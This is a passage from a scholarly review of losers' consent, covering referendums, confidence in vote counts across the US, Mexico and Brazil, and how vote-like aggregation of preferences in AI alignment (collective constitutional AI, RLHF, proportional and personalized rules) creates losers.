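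Doubting that a vote was fair is different from refusing to accept its result. In *Emotions, Cognitions and Moderation*, Nadeau, Bélanger and Atikcan asked 1,514 people in early July 2016 whether the government should accept the result and leave the EU, or reject it and hold a second referendum. Among Leave voters, 93 percent wanted the government to accept the result. Of the Remain voters, 37 percent did, 53 percent did not and 10 percent were undecided. In Canada in 1988, 58 percent of losers accepted that the government had the right to act.

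The question's wording may exaggerate the difference. People who accepted that Leave had won but wanted a vote on the terms of departure had no answer that fitted their view. Some may also have known that the referendum was legally only advisory.

Losers who accepted the result were at least as satisfied with democracy as the winners, so the whole gap came from the "sore" losers, who rejected it. Those who accepted it were less angry about the result than the sore losers, knew more about the EU, felt less attached to the EU and had more often decided how to vote in the last week of the campaign. Losers' consent therefore came partly from knowledge and principle, and partly from people who had never been very sure of their choice. Deeply committed losers are harder to persuade to accept a result, and a referendum campaign encourages commitment.

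Anger about a result and refusal to accept it are so closely linked that a survey cannot show which comes first. In *Losers’ consent and emotions in the aftermath of the Brexit referendum*, Tilley and Hobolt therefore ran an experiment that made some participants angry or happy. Anger made losers less willing to accept the process as legitimate. Lawall and colleagues had found that reminding angry Democrats of a defeat did not increase their support for violence or weaken their democratic norms. Both results can be right, because a person can think a vote was unfair without wanting to break the rules.

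Van der Eijk and Rose expect similar reactions to other referendums that are emotional, closely divided and hard to reverse, and that turn the two sides into rival identities. One of their examples is Belgium's 1950 vote on whether King Leopold III should return from exile. About 58 percent said yes, but support was 72 percent in Dutch-speaking Flanders and only 42 percent in French-speaking Wallonia. The losers refused to accept the result. When the king came back, strikes and deadly clashes followed, mainly in Wallonia, and within weeks he handed his powers to his son.

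### Voting several times a year

Switzerland holds national votes up to four times a year, often on several questions at once. Citizens can force a vote on a new law with 50,000 signatures and on a constitutional amendment with 100,000. These rights could make defeat easier to bear because they spread losses among many people. If 30 votes each end 60 to 40 and opinions on the questions are unrelated, the average voter loses 12 times, and about 96 percent lose between 7 and 17 times. In a single referendum with the same result, 40 percent of voters would bear the whole loss.

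People who lose a Swiss referendum can also get another chance. In 2014 just over half of voters approved limits on immigration that threatened the country's agreement with the EU on free movement. In 2020 the party behind that proposal asked voters to end free movement altogether, and 62 percent voted no. Most people who had lost in 2014 were presumably among the winners six years later.

Direct votes may also help people who lost the last election, because these voters can still defeat a government's law or get a policy that no governing party offers. Leemann and Stadelmann-Steffen (2022) argue that direct democracy narrows the gap in satisfaction with democracy between election winners and losers. Leininger, in a dissertation on direct democracy, found that the outcomes of Swiss votes matched public opinion more often than not, which would give election losers more of what they want. Bernauer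 and Vatter's finding on direct democracy is similar, though Switzerland's broad coalitions may explain it.

Marien and Kern review research showing that citizens with more direct democratic rights tend to be more satisfied, but the evidence on frequent use of those rights is mixed. One explanation is that having the right to force a vote reassures everyone, while each vote disappoints the losing side. Another is that distrust leads to votes, because people who distrust the authorities have more reason to collect signatures. Frequent votes can also tire people. In Kern, Marien and Muradova's mock referendums, acceptance fell with every defeat.

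Frequent votes do little for people who are outnumbered on the questions they care about most. In 1992 Swiss voters narrowly rejected membership of the European Economic Area, although every mainly French-speaking canton voted for it. In 2009, 57.5 percent of voters approved a ban on building minarets. Muslims were about one in twenty residents, and many were foreigners who could not vote, so repeating the referendum would not have given them a realistic chance of winning. Marien and Kern point out that researchers have studied whether direct votes harm minorities, but have little evidence on how minorities judge the procedure.

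## Losers' trust that the votes were counted correctly

Voters on the losing side can consent to the result only if they believe they lost. Those who think officials miscounted or invented ballots do not regard the other side as the winner, and may see protesting the result as defending democracy. They can support every rule of elections and still refuse to accept the government.

Confidence in the count is the narrow belief that officials recorded and added up the votes as voters cast them. American surveys usually ask people how confident they are that their vote "was counted as intended", with answers from very confident to not at all confident. Stewart (2022) distinguishes trust in the administration of elections from confidence in the electoral process as a whole, and both from trust in government.

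Confidence in the count also differs from satisfaction with democracy and from acceptance of the result. A UK Independence Party voter in 2015 could believe that officials had counted every ballot correctly and still resent that the party won only one seat. When the US Supreme Court ended the Florida recount in 2000, Al Gore thought officials should have gone on counting, but he conceded, saying, "while I strongly disagree with the court's decision, I accept it."

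### One's own ballot and everyone else's

People trust the count of their own ballot much more than the national count. Sances and Stewart (2014), in *Partisanship and Voter Confidence, 2000–2012*, compared about 30 national surveys and found that the share giving the most confident answer was about 30 percentage points higher when the question was about the respondent's own vote. The share most confident about their own vote changed little between 2000 and 2012, while confidence in the national count fell by about 30 points, almost entirely because of a drop of about 40 points among Republicans.

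Voters have usually seen their own polling place and met the people who run it, but they know about counting elsewhere mainly from the news. Sances and Stewart suggest that the less people know about a public service, the more they rely on their party to judge it. They therefore recommend that officials use the question about a voter's own vote to judge whether a reform has worked, since the answers depend less on which party won.

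### How American confidence follows the winner

Sances and Stewart also compared how confidence changed after the elections of 2004, 2006, 2008 and 2012 among people who had voted for the winning side and among those who had voted for the losing side. The share who were very confident that their own vote was counted correctly rose by about 20 points among winners and fell by about 2 among losers, a difference of 22 points (standard error 8). For the national count, the difference between the two changes was 32 points (standard error 9).

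Nearly all of the first effect came from winners becoming more confident rather than losers becoming suspicious. But these figures compare polls of different people, some taken almost a year before or after the vote.

Surveys that reinterviewed the same people mostly found that winning raised confidence in the count. In 2008, it raised confidence that one's own vote was counted correctly by 15 points and confidence in the national count by 47 points. In 2012, the increases were 11 and 15 points. Winning had no such effect in 2004, probably because about 85 percent of the winning Republicans were already very confident before the vote.

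Voters also respond to the winner in their own state. Sances and Stewart used a regression discontinuity design to compare states where Barack Obama finished just above and just below 50 percent in 2012. Winning a state raised confidence in the state's count by 28 points among the winning party's voters, relative to the other party's voters, and raised confidence in the count of their own vote by 13. It had no effect on their confidence in the national count. The estimates rely on the few states with close results, but general trust in government does not easily explain them, because it should have affected all three answers.

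Election Updates' *Voter Confidence in the 2018 Election* reports that the usual rise in confidence did not follow the 2018 midterms, and that supporters of the winning party were not especially confident. This may be because the Democrats won the House of Representatives while the Republicans kept the Senate, so neither side had clearly won.

The largest reversal came in 2024. After Donald Trump lost in 2020, 21 percent of his voters told the Pew Research Center that officials had run the election well. After he won in 2024, 93 percent did. Kamala Harris's voters were less confident in 2024 than Joe Biden's had been in 2020, but 84 percent of them still thought officials had run the election well. That was four times the share among Trump's voters after his 2020 loss.

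### The 2026 midterms

By October 2026 Republicans had held the White House for almost two years, and the gap between the parties in confidence in the vote count had narrowed. AP's *Democrats' faith in election results is falling but exceeds Republicans'* (2026) reports the share of registered voters with a great deal or quite a bit of confidence that officials would count the midterm votes accurately. Among Democrats it fell from 75 percent in 2022 to 55 percent, while among Republicans it rose from 26 to 38 percent. Independents stayed at 34 percent.

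These changes cannot be reactions to the result, because no votes had come in yet. Voters were judging who might interfere with the count. About nine in ten Democrats said that a president trying to influence election outcomes was a major problem, compared with two in ten Republicans. About seven in ten Republicans said the same of ineligible people voting, compared with a quarter of Democrats. Distrust also seems to have affected how people planned to vote. Pew's *Broad Public Confidence in Elections in the U.S.* (Van Green, 2026) found that fewer Democrats planned to vote by mail than in recent years.

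The Democrats then won control of Congress. States United Democracy Center's *Survey* questioned the same 1,222 Americans in the last week of October and again in the two weeks after the vote. The share of Democrats who were completely or fairly confident that American elections are free, fair and secure rose from 56 to 73 percent. The share of Republicans who were only slightly or not at all confident rose from 34 to 39 percent. The two figures come from opposite ends of the scale, so they are not exactly comparable, but again the winners seem to have moved further than the losers.

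Pew surveyed 7,692 people who voted in the midterms. Van Green (2026), in *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration*, emphasized that many of them trusted the count of their own ballot, including 81 percent of those who backed Republican candidates. The table gives more figures from the same survey, as reported in *Pew survey finds 83% of voters say midterms were run well nationwide* (2026).

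| Share of voters who thought or were confident that | Voted Democratic for the House | Voted Republican for the House | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials counted their own ballot accurately | 98% | 81% | 17 points |
| Officials accurately counted ballots cast at polling places nationwide | 97% | 76% | 21 points |
| Officials ran the elections well nationwide | 97% | 63% | 34 points |
| Officials accurately counted mail ballots nationwide | 94% | 44% | 50 points |

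Most losers trusted the election on every measure except mail ballots. Republicans' confidence in mail ballots was almost the same after the 2022 midterms, at 41 percent, although their party won the House that year. If losing had caused their doubts, their confidence should have been clearly higher in 2022, so there must be another cause. The most obvious is that their party's leader has attacked mail voting for years.

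### Two kinds of losers in Mexico

The American figures compare one winning party with one losing party, but Mexico's 2012 presidential election had two large groups of losers with very different histories. Enrique Peña Nieto of the PRI won with 38 percent of the vote. Andrés Manuel López Obrador, of the left, received 32 percent, and Josefina Vázquez Mota of the PAN, the party then in government, received 25 percent.

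In Mexico's 2006 presidential election, the left's candidate, López Obrador, lost by 0.56 percentage points and rejected the result. Nearly 40 percent of his voters disagreed that the election had been clean and fair, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the winner's voters. The PRI had ruled Mexico for about seven decades, partly by manipulating elections, and the left believed that fraud had cost it the presidency in 1988. Voters for the winner's party, the PAN, had seen it win the presidency twice under the same electoral institutions.

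Cantú and García-Ponce (2015), in *Partisan losers' effects*, compared surveys from two weeks before the 2012 election and one month after it with an exit poll of more than 7,000 voters. The exit poll is especially useful because it reached voters before they knew who had won. López Obrador's voters were already about 16 percentage points less likely than others to be very confident that officials would respect and count their votes. Vázquez Mota's voters were as confident as everyone else on election day, and expressed more distrust only after they learned that she had lost.

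So defeat explains one group's distrust, while the other group's came from experience or from their candidate, who warned of fraud throughout the campaign. The data can't show which. The change among PAN voters is also less certain than it looks, because the three surveys sampled different people. Before the election, 19 percent of respondents favored Vázquez Mota, but a month after it only 8 percent said they had voted for her. Some of her voters had probably stopped admitting it, and those who still did may have been the most aggrieved.

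Distrust of this kind can last for years. According to *Who Believes in Fraud in the 2006 Mexican Presidential Election*, at least a quarter of Mexicans still claimed in 2021, more than two years into López Obrador's presidency, that he had won in 2006, although there is no sign of irregularities large enough to change the result.

### Wishful judgment, surprise and claims of fraud

Researchers offer three main explanations for losers' doubts. The first is wishful judgment, a form of face-saving in which people judge the count by whether they like the result. This explanation fits the PAN voters, Denmark's narrowly defeated candidates, and Britain's Leave and Remain voters, whose opinions of fairness also followed the result.

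Surprise may also lower losers' trust in the count. Most supporters expect their own side to win, and they may feel cheated when it loses. In *Suspicious Minds*, Mongrain (2023) tested whether losers who had expected victory trusted the count less than losers who had expected defeat, using the American National Election Studies from six presidential elections between 1996 and 2020. In most years expectations made little difference, much as Blais and Gélineau found for satisfaction in Canada. The exception was 2020, when people surprised by the result had less confidence in the count, whether they were losers, independents or even winners.

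A voter who suspects fraud after an unexpected defeat may be reasoning sensibly from mistaken beliefs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a voter sees a 2 percent chance that the other side will rig the count, and thinks that rigging would defeat the voter's candidate nine times in ten. If the voter expected an honest race to be even, a defeat should raise that suspicion only to about 4 percent. If the voter was 90 percent sure of winning an honest race, a defeat should raise it to about 16 percent. If the candidate had also warned of fraud for months, so that the voter's suspicion started at 20 percent, the same unexpected defeat should raise it to 69 percent.

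In this example, surprise lowers trust much more among people who already suspect fraud, which would explain why Mongrain found an effect only in 2020. Trump had told his supporters both that he would win easily and that his opponents would cheat, so anyone who believed both claims was prepared before the vote to explain a defeat as fraud.

In *Elite rhetoric can undermine democratic norms*, Clayton and colleagues (2021) showed some members of a panel of Americans a series of Trump's statements attacking the legitimacy of the 2020 election. Among people who approved of his performance as president, the statements reduced trust in elections and increased the belief that the election was rigged, but had no measurable effect on support for political violence or belief in democracy. Leaders' claims seem to change what supporters believe about a particular election more easily than what they think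 of democracy.

Claims of fraud also seem to persuade mainly people who already support the leader making them. PBS News' *How Trump's mail voting claims are affecting voters* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll which found that Trump's unfounded claim that mail ballots lead to fraud was persuading his loyal supporters and almost no one else. Hernández-Huerta and Cantú (2021), in *Public Distrust in Disputed Elections*, found in Latin American data that when a losing candidate disputes the outcome, people who voted for a losing candidate think even less of the election's integrity. Candidates probably refuse to concede more often when an election has real problems, so those problems, rather than the refusals, may explain part of this difference.

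Leaders' claims are the best explanation for the contrast between the American losers of 2020 and 2024. Harris conceded the day after the election, whereas Trump insisted for years that he had won. Wishful judgment should have affected both groups. But the elections also differed in other ways. In 2020 the counting took days, and Biden overtook Trump in several states as officials added mail ballots, which looked suspicious to people who did not know why.

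### Washington in 2021 and Brasília in 2023

Two attacks followed elections that an incumbent had lost and refused to concede. On January 6, 2021, Congress met to count the electoral votes that made Biden president. Trump told a rally nearby that he had won, and a crowd of his supporters stormed the Capitol and stopped the count for several hours. Congress finished the count that night, although 147 Republican members voted to reject the results of at least one state.

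In Brazil, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva defeated President Jair Bolsonaro in October 2022 by 50.9 percent to 49.1. Bolsonaro had claimed for years, without evidence, that fraudsters could manipulate the country's electronic voting machines. He never clearly conceded, and his party asked the electoral court to annul the votes from more than half of the machines. The court refused and fined the party. On January 8, 2023, a week after Lula took office, thousands of Bolsonaro's supporters broke into Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace.

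The Americans attacked when they could still hope to prevent a legal step in the transfer of power. In Brazil every step was complete, and many of the attackers wanted the army to remove the new government. The speaker of Brazil's lower house, an ally of Bolsonaro, recognized Lula's victory on election night, while most Republicans in the U.S. House of Representatives voted against accepting some of Biden's electoral votes.

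The later consequences differed even more. Brazil's electoral court barred Bolsonaro from running for office until 2030, and in 2025 the Supreme Court sentenced him to more than 27 years in prison for plotting a coup. Trump won the next presidential election and granted clemency to about 1,500 people charged over the attack on the Capitol.

Brazil's voting machines produced a national result within hours, while the United States took days to reach one, but an attack followed in both countries. A fast count is therefore not enough to prevent violence if the losing leader disputes the outcome. Distrust alone does not lead to violence either, since tens of millions of people in each country doubted the result and a few thousand joined the attacks.

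### Elections with real problems

Losers are sometimes right to doubt an election, but their doubt is not reliable evidence that it was flawed. Experts rated the procedures of Mexico's 2012 election at 80 on a scale from 25 to 100, slightly above the US election of the same year. A month after the election, only 60 percent of Mexicans considered the process free and fair. Judging whether doubts are warranted requires evidence about the election from sources other than voters.

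*The costs of electoral fraud*, by Fortin-Rittberger, Harfst and Dingler, matches survey answers from voters in 48 elections in 29 countries, held between 1996 and 2004, with an index of electoral problems based on outside reports. The index covers election law, the campaign, the competence of officials, violence and fraud on polling day. About 35 percent of the elections had some form of fraud, from technical faults in a few polling stations to largely invented results.

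People were less satisfied with democracy where elections had more problems, with a correlation of −0.55 between the index and a country's average satisfaction. Thailand was an exception in 2001. Officials had to repeat the vote in 62 of 400 districts after violent protests and allegations of vote-buying, but Thais were still among the most satisfied people in the study.

*The costs of electoral fraud* found that winners were more satisfied than losers only where officials had conducted the election impartially. Where there were clear signs of manipulation, winning or losing made no difference to satisfaction. These results did not support the paper's initial expectation that winners would mind fraud less than losers because they get the policies they want either way.

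A narrow winner–loser gap can be a bad sign. If voters think that whoever controls the count decides the result, even supporters of the winning party may not feel that their votes chose the government.

This finding is hard to reconcile with Nadeau, Daoust and Dassonneville, who used the same survey project and found smaller gaps between winners and losers in better democracies. The two studies measure different things, since a country can run honest elections and still have weak courts. The earlier study also includes few badly rigged elections, so its result may depend on a handful of countries. It examines satisfaction, not confidence in the count, so it cannot show whether losers in the flawed elections knew about the flaws.

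### What might raise losers' confidence

If distrust comes from fear of fraud at the polling station, the presence of election observers should reassure voters. Cantú and García-Ponce tested this by matching the voters in their exit poll with records of how many observers were at each polling place. Voters were no more confident where observers were present, whichever candidate they supported. Representatives of the voter's own party made no reliable difference either. But the test was weak, because only about a tenth of the respondents voted where there was more than one observer for every four polling stations, and some voters may not have noticed the observers.

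Better voting equipment has not reliably raised trust in the count. After the Florida recount of 2000, the US government paid for new voting machines, partly to restore trust. By 2008, according to Sances and Stewart, voters in counties that had replaced electronic machines with paper ballots were 12 percentage points less likely to be very confident that their own vote was counted correctly than voters in counties that had always used paper. In counties that had switched from paper to electronic machines, the difference was 4 points. Counties that had always used electronic machines did not differ significantly from those that had always used paper. Changing the system seems to have lowered confidence, whichever way a county changed it. By 2012 none of these differences was significant, so voters may need time to get used to a new system.

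Audits, which recheck a sample or all of the ballots, can correct mistakes, but they may not convince losers. In 2021 Republican state senators in Arizona hired a company to recount by hand the 2.1 million ballots cast in Maricopa County, and it found slightly more votes for Biden than the official count had. The next year most Republican voters nationwide still lacked confidence in the count of mail ballots. This is only one case, and a national poll cannot show what voters in Arizona thought, but it suggests that an audit does little to convince losers if their party's leaders keep disputing the result.

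*Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in the United States and Brazil in which two kinds of message raised confidence in elections. In the first, figures on the losing side accepted the result, though they had no partisan reason to defend it. The second explained in advance how officials protect the count and which false claims to expect.

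States United Democracy Center's *Tracking Attitudes About Voters' Confidence in Elections* attributes part of the rise in confidence after the 2024 election to influential officials no longer claiming fraud. But they stopped after winning, so the polls cannot be used to tell how much of the rise came from the end of those claims and how much from the victory.

A concession by the losing candidate needs no organizing and reaches the voters most likely to doubt the result. Its effect may be limited, and it is hard to isolate because candidates choose whether to concede. Vázquez Mota accepted her defeat in 2012 and her voters still came to distrust the election, whereas the voters of López Obrador, who went to court, had distrusted it from the start. A concession may do more to stop doubts from turning into a campaign against the result than to prevent them. ABC News' *About 6 in 10 Americans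 are confident the election will be conducted* (October 2026) reported that most Americans were not confident that Trump would accept the midterm results if his party lost.

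## Losing when an AI's behavior is set by aggregation

People can also lose votes outside elections, including votes on how an AI chatbot should behave. Companies that build chatbots have to decide, for example, whether their systems take sides in political disputes, and some have combined many people's preferences to make such decisions. One method builds on constitutional AI, in which a model compares pairs of its own answers against a list of principles, called the constitution, and the developer trains it toward the answers that fit better. In the public version, participants propose principles and vote on them, and the developer puts those with enough support into the constitution.

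In the other method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. The developer pools these choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives every answer a single score, and then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this treats disagreement between raters as error in measuring one shared standard. If raters want different things, fitting the model amounts to holding a vote. A loser here is someone whose preferred principle or answer did not prevail.

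### What happened to the views that lost

Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe a vote on principles that researchers at the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran with 1,002 American adults. Participants proposed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they voted, and each statement received a score:

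score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

Statements needed a score of about 0.72 to enter the constitution. If 90 percent of one group and 79 percent of the other agreed, the score was 0.71 and the statement failed, so a large majority in both groups was not always enough. On some contested questions both sides lost. For example, a statement that put the common good above individual rights was rejected, and so was one that put individual liberty above collective welfare.

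People whose statements fail lose less than the losers of an election, because the other side's principle does not take effect either. But the disagreement returns whenever an answer has to favor one side, and Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model. Participants reported no negative experiences on a feedback form, but the researchers describe no follow-up asking people whose statements failed whether they accepted the result.

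For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts. Their rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time with those of a model applying OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's chatbots should behave. OpenAI then looked for changes that participants broadly supported and left disagreements among them for later research. Participants could lose even when they broadly agreed, because OpenAI's internal reviewers rejected or postponed some proposals. The company did not check the final proposals with participants, so their reactions are unknown.

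No developer seems to have published a comparable exercise in 2026. In January Anthropic released a 79-page constitution for its model Claude. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Anthropic describes the document as a statement of the company's own intentions. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, concludes that large developers have explored democratic methods but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted them. Pooled ratings, however, are a standard part of training.

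### Whether losers know that they lost

Unlike voters, who learn the result of an election, raters usually learn nothing about how others chose, and the rule that turns their choices into scores is hard even for specialists to see. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the scores rank answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer a point for each alternative that each person ranks below it. Many developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice, which produces the Copeland rule, where answers are ranked by how many head-to-head contests they win.

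The two rules can pick different winners. Suppose 60 raters prefer answer A to answer B, and 40 prefer B to A. The chatbot also produces a paraphrase of B, which everyone ranks just below B.

| Answer | Borda points | Head-to-head contests won |
|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 2 |
| B | 140 | 1 |
| Paraphrase of B | 40 | 0 |

B wins under the Borda count and A under the Copeland rule. Without the paraphrase, A would win under both. Who loses therefore depends on the choice of aggregation rule and on how many versions of the same answer the chatbot happened to produce, and neither the 60 nor the 40 would find this out.

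Losses that people do not notice may cause little resentment. After the American election of 2000, the gap in satisfaction between winners and losers opened only once the outcome was clear. But people who do not know they lost have not consented to the result, and if they later discover a pattern in a chatbot's answers, they may suspect that someone arranged it.

### Whether losers can win next time

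In Przeworski's account, losers comply because another election is coming. Anthropic and OpenAI did not promise participants a second vote. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the feedback mechanisms the company is investing in, but this does not commit the company to a date for another vote.

The comparison may be too pessimistic, because developers replace their models far more often than countries hold elections. A principle that lost this year could enter the next version within months, but only if the developer asks people again and some have changed their minds, or if the aggregation rule takes earlier defeats into account.

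Researchers have designed such rules under the name perpetual voting. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) describes their aim as giving every group a reasonable expectation of getting its way at some point in a long series of decisions. One approach is to give more weight to people who have lost more often, but *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) cites a proof that no rule with weights based only on the number of defeats always gives groups a share of decisions proportional to their size.

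### Dividing ten principles among three blocs

Proportional rules that work give losers partial influence, much as proportional representation gives losing parties seats. For example, if three blocs with 60, 30 and 10 percent of the participants each want a different version of all ten principles in a constitution, a proportional rule would let them decide six, three and one of the principles, respectively.

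| Rule | 60 percent bloc | 30 percent bloc | 10 percent bloc | Average per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority on each principle | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Proportional allocation | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4.6 |

Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, study rules that produce the result in the second row. One of them, proportional approval voting, counts a person's first win as 1 point, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, and chooses the decisions with the highest total. With 100 participants, the smallest bloc's only principle is worth 10 points, one for each of its 10 members. Giving that principle to the 60-member largest bloc as a seventh win would add 60/7, or about 8.6 points, so the smallest bloc keeps it.

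Nobody has to define the blocs in advance, because the guarantee covers any group whose members agree. A group that agrees on only half the decisions is entitled to about half as much. Proportional approval voting needs everyone's votes on all the decisions before it can start. Another rule, sequential Phragmén, works one decision at a time but gives a weaker guarantee.

Chandak and colleagues tested such rules on the Moral Machine dataset, a large collection of people's answers about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. They trained a model of each country's preferences and used the models to cast votes. Where countries disagreed substantially, proportional rules spread satisfaction more evenly than a single model trained on everyone's answers did. Because the votes were predictions, the test shows how a rule would divide the decisions but not whether anyone would accept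 them.

Proportionality lowers the average number of principles a participant gets, from 6 to 4.6 in the example, because most participants belong to the bloc that gives up four. The principles also differ in importance, so the 10 percent bloc could use its single win on the question that matters most to everyone else.

A larger problem is that principles chosen separately may not fit together. Suppose the 60 percent bloc wants the chatbot to answer medical questions in full and to add warnings about when to see a doctor. The 30 percent bloc wants no medical answers, and so sees no need for warnings. If the first bloc wins the principle about answers and the second wins the one about warnings, the chatbot gives full medical answers without warnings, which neither bloc wanted. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that many real issues are connected. A voting rule, unlike negotiation between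 coalition parties, gives no chance to notice such a clash.

Some principles also protect people who did not vote. If the 10 percent bloc used its win to let the chatbot help users find a stranger's home address, the stranger could be harmed, and the bloc's claim to a fair share would not justify that. A developer would have to put such protections outside the vote, as constitutions do with basic rights. Someone has to decide which protections to include, and people who disagree with that decision lose without getting any share of influence over it.

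Other proposals divide answers instead of principles. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a chatbot could list several typical views or vary its answers at random. Researchers call the broader approach pluralistic alignment. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a small set of reward models that together reflect the distribution of people's judgments, so that some of the models preserve a minority's preferences. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) sets out conditions that such a set must meet to represent a population fairly, but acknowledges that compressing many people's preferences always loses something.

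In a controlled test, keeping groups apart during training reduced the difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points and raised overall accuracy from 46.9 to 67.9 percent (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026, *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*). The setting was artificial and free of noise, so the gains may be smaller in a real chatbot.

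A chatbot can respond well to a disputed political question by listing several views, but it cannot decide whether to refuse a dangerous request that way. If it refused 60 percent of the time, to match the size of the largest bloc, a user who asked five times would have a 92 percent chance of getting at least one answer.

Even when the principles in an AI's constitution are divided fairly, the losers get less than a losing party gets under proportional representation, because no representative can argue for a principle they favored when it conflicts with another during a conversation with the AI.

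### Whether losers can check the count

Participants in the Anthropic experiment could check more than most voters can, because Huang and colleagues published the anonymized votes and the code, which anyone can use to recompute the scores. OpenAI also released its participants' rankings.

After the votes were counted, researchers merged and reworded statements before training, and Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the finished model followed its principles. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) identifies many points besides a vote on principles at which people could make collective decisions, from whether to build a system at all to the choice of training data. A loser who dislikes an answer therefore cannot tell whether it comes from the vote, the data or a decision inside the company.

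When ratings are pooled, there is usually no separate count to check, because the reward model combines the ratings as it learns from them. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes learning a reward model for each person and then using an explicit voting rule to combine them. Auditors could then repeat the vote, although they would be counting preferences predicted by the models.

Checking the result may matter less than this comparison implies, since the Arizona recount seems to have done little to persuade losers. But a vote on a chatbot's principles also has no losing candidate who could concede.

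### Changing one's own settings

Someone who loses a vote about a chatbot's behavior may be able to change the settings for their own use, while people who lose an election cannot opt out of the winners' tax code. OpenAI expects no single set of behaviors to suit everyone. It is investing in personalization and may later offer several defaults that reflect different values.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that developers should learn what each user wants instead of combining everyone's preferences. Under aggregation, someone with minority tastes in formality, level of detail and style gets a model that matches none of them. Personal settings remove these losses, so these users have no defeat to consent to. One of the principles in Anthropic's experiment favored the least scary response, and the model trained on it declined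 to tell a scary story about death. A setting that allows scary stories would help a user who enjoys horror more than a fairer voting rule would.

People who lose a vote on how chatbots behave can change their own chatbot or switch to another company's, but this helps only with choices that mainly affect the user. Someone who wants chatbots to refuse to write political propaganda cannot stop others from producing it by doing either. Such limits are among the most disputed questions. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which analyzes PRISM, a dataset of people's preferences about chatbots, finds open disagreement about guardrails and calls the idea of a single aligned model an "illusion of consensus".

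The company also decides which settings exist, and people who never change them get the default. Conitzer and colleagues also think that giving each group its own system could divide people unnecessarily, and that systems with different goals might come into conflict. A national government may need one system for all its citizens, and those who dislike it could not switch to another.

### An experiment on losing, but not about AI

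No published experiment seems to have tested whether people accept losing a vote on an AI system's behavior. In the closest one, *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) used AI to help people accept decisions about labor policy. They asked 181 Americans to vote on three proposals, such as a minimum wage of $30 an hour, and then told every participant that the decision had gone against them. About half first explored a display that placed other participants on a scale of support and played recordings of them describing their experiences. Some participants had also given a long interview to an AI program.

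Among people who had not given an interview, the display raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and willingness to abide by the decision by 0.34 (90 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64). Among interviewees, it raised trust by only about 0.18, perhaps because they had put more into the process and took the defeat harder. One participant said majority support was "not a reason" for a decision.

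The researchers chose which participants appeared in the display so that their average support matched the announced result. People therefore came to trust the outcome based on a misleading picture of opinion. A display like this could also help losers accept a rigged decision. The policies were hypothetical, and the study could not compare losers with winners because everyone lost.

A better test would have people vote on the principles of a chatbot that they then use for several weeks. Researchers could survey their opinions first and assign them at random to panels with different majorities. Random assignment would determine who wins, so researchers would not need to invent results, as in the Irish mock referendums. Some panels would use majority rule and others proportional allocation, and some participants in each could change their own settings. About 400 people in each group would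 be enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

The main question should be whether the developer has the right to apply the panel's decision to people who voted against it, which is separate from whether they are satisfied with the chatbot. Researchers should also record whether losers keep using the chatbot and take part in a second vote. At least one principle put to the vote should concern harm to other people, because losers cannot undo that kind of defeat by changing their own settings.
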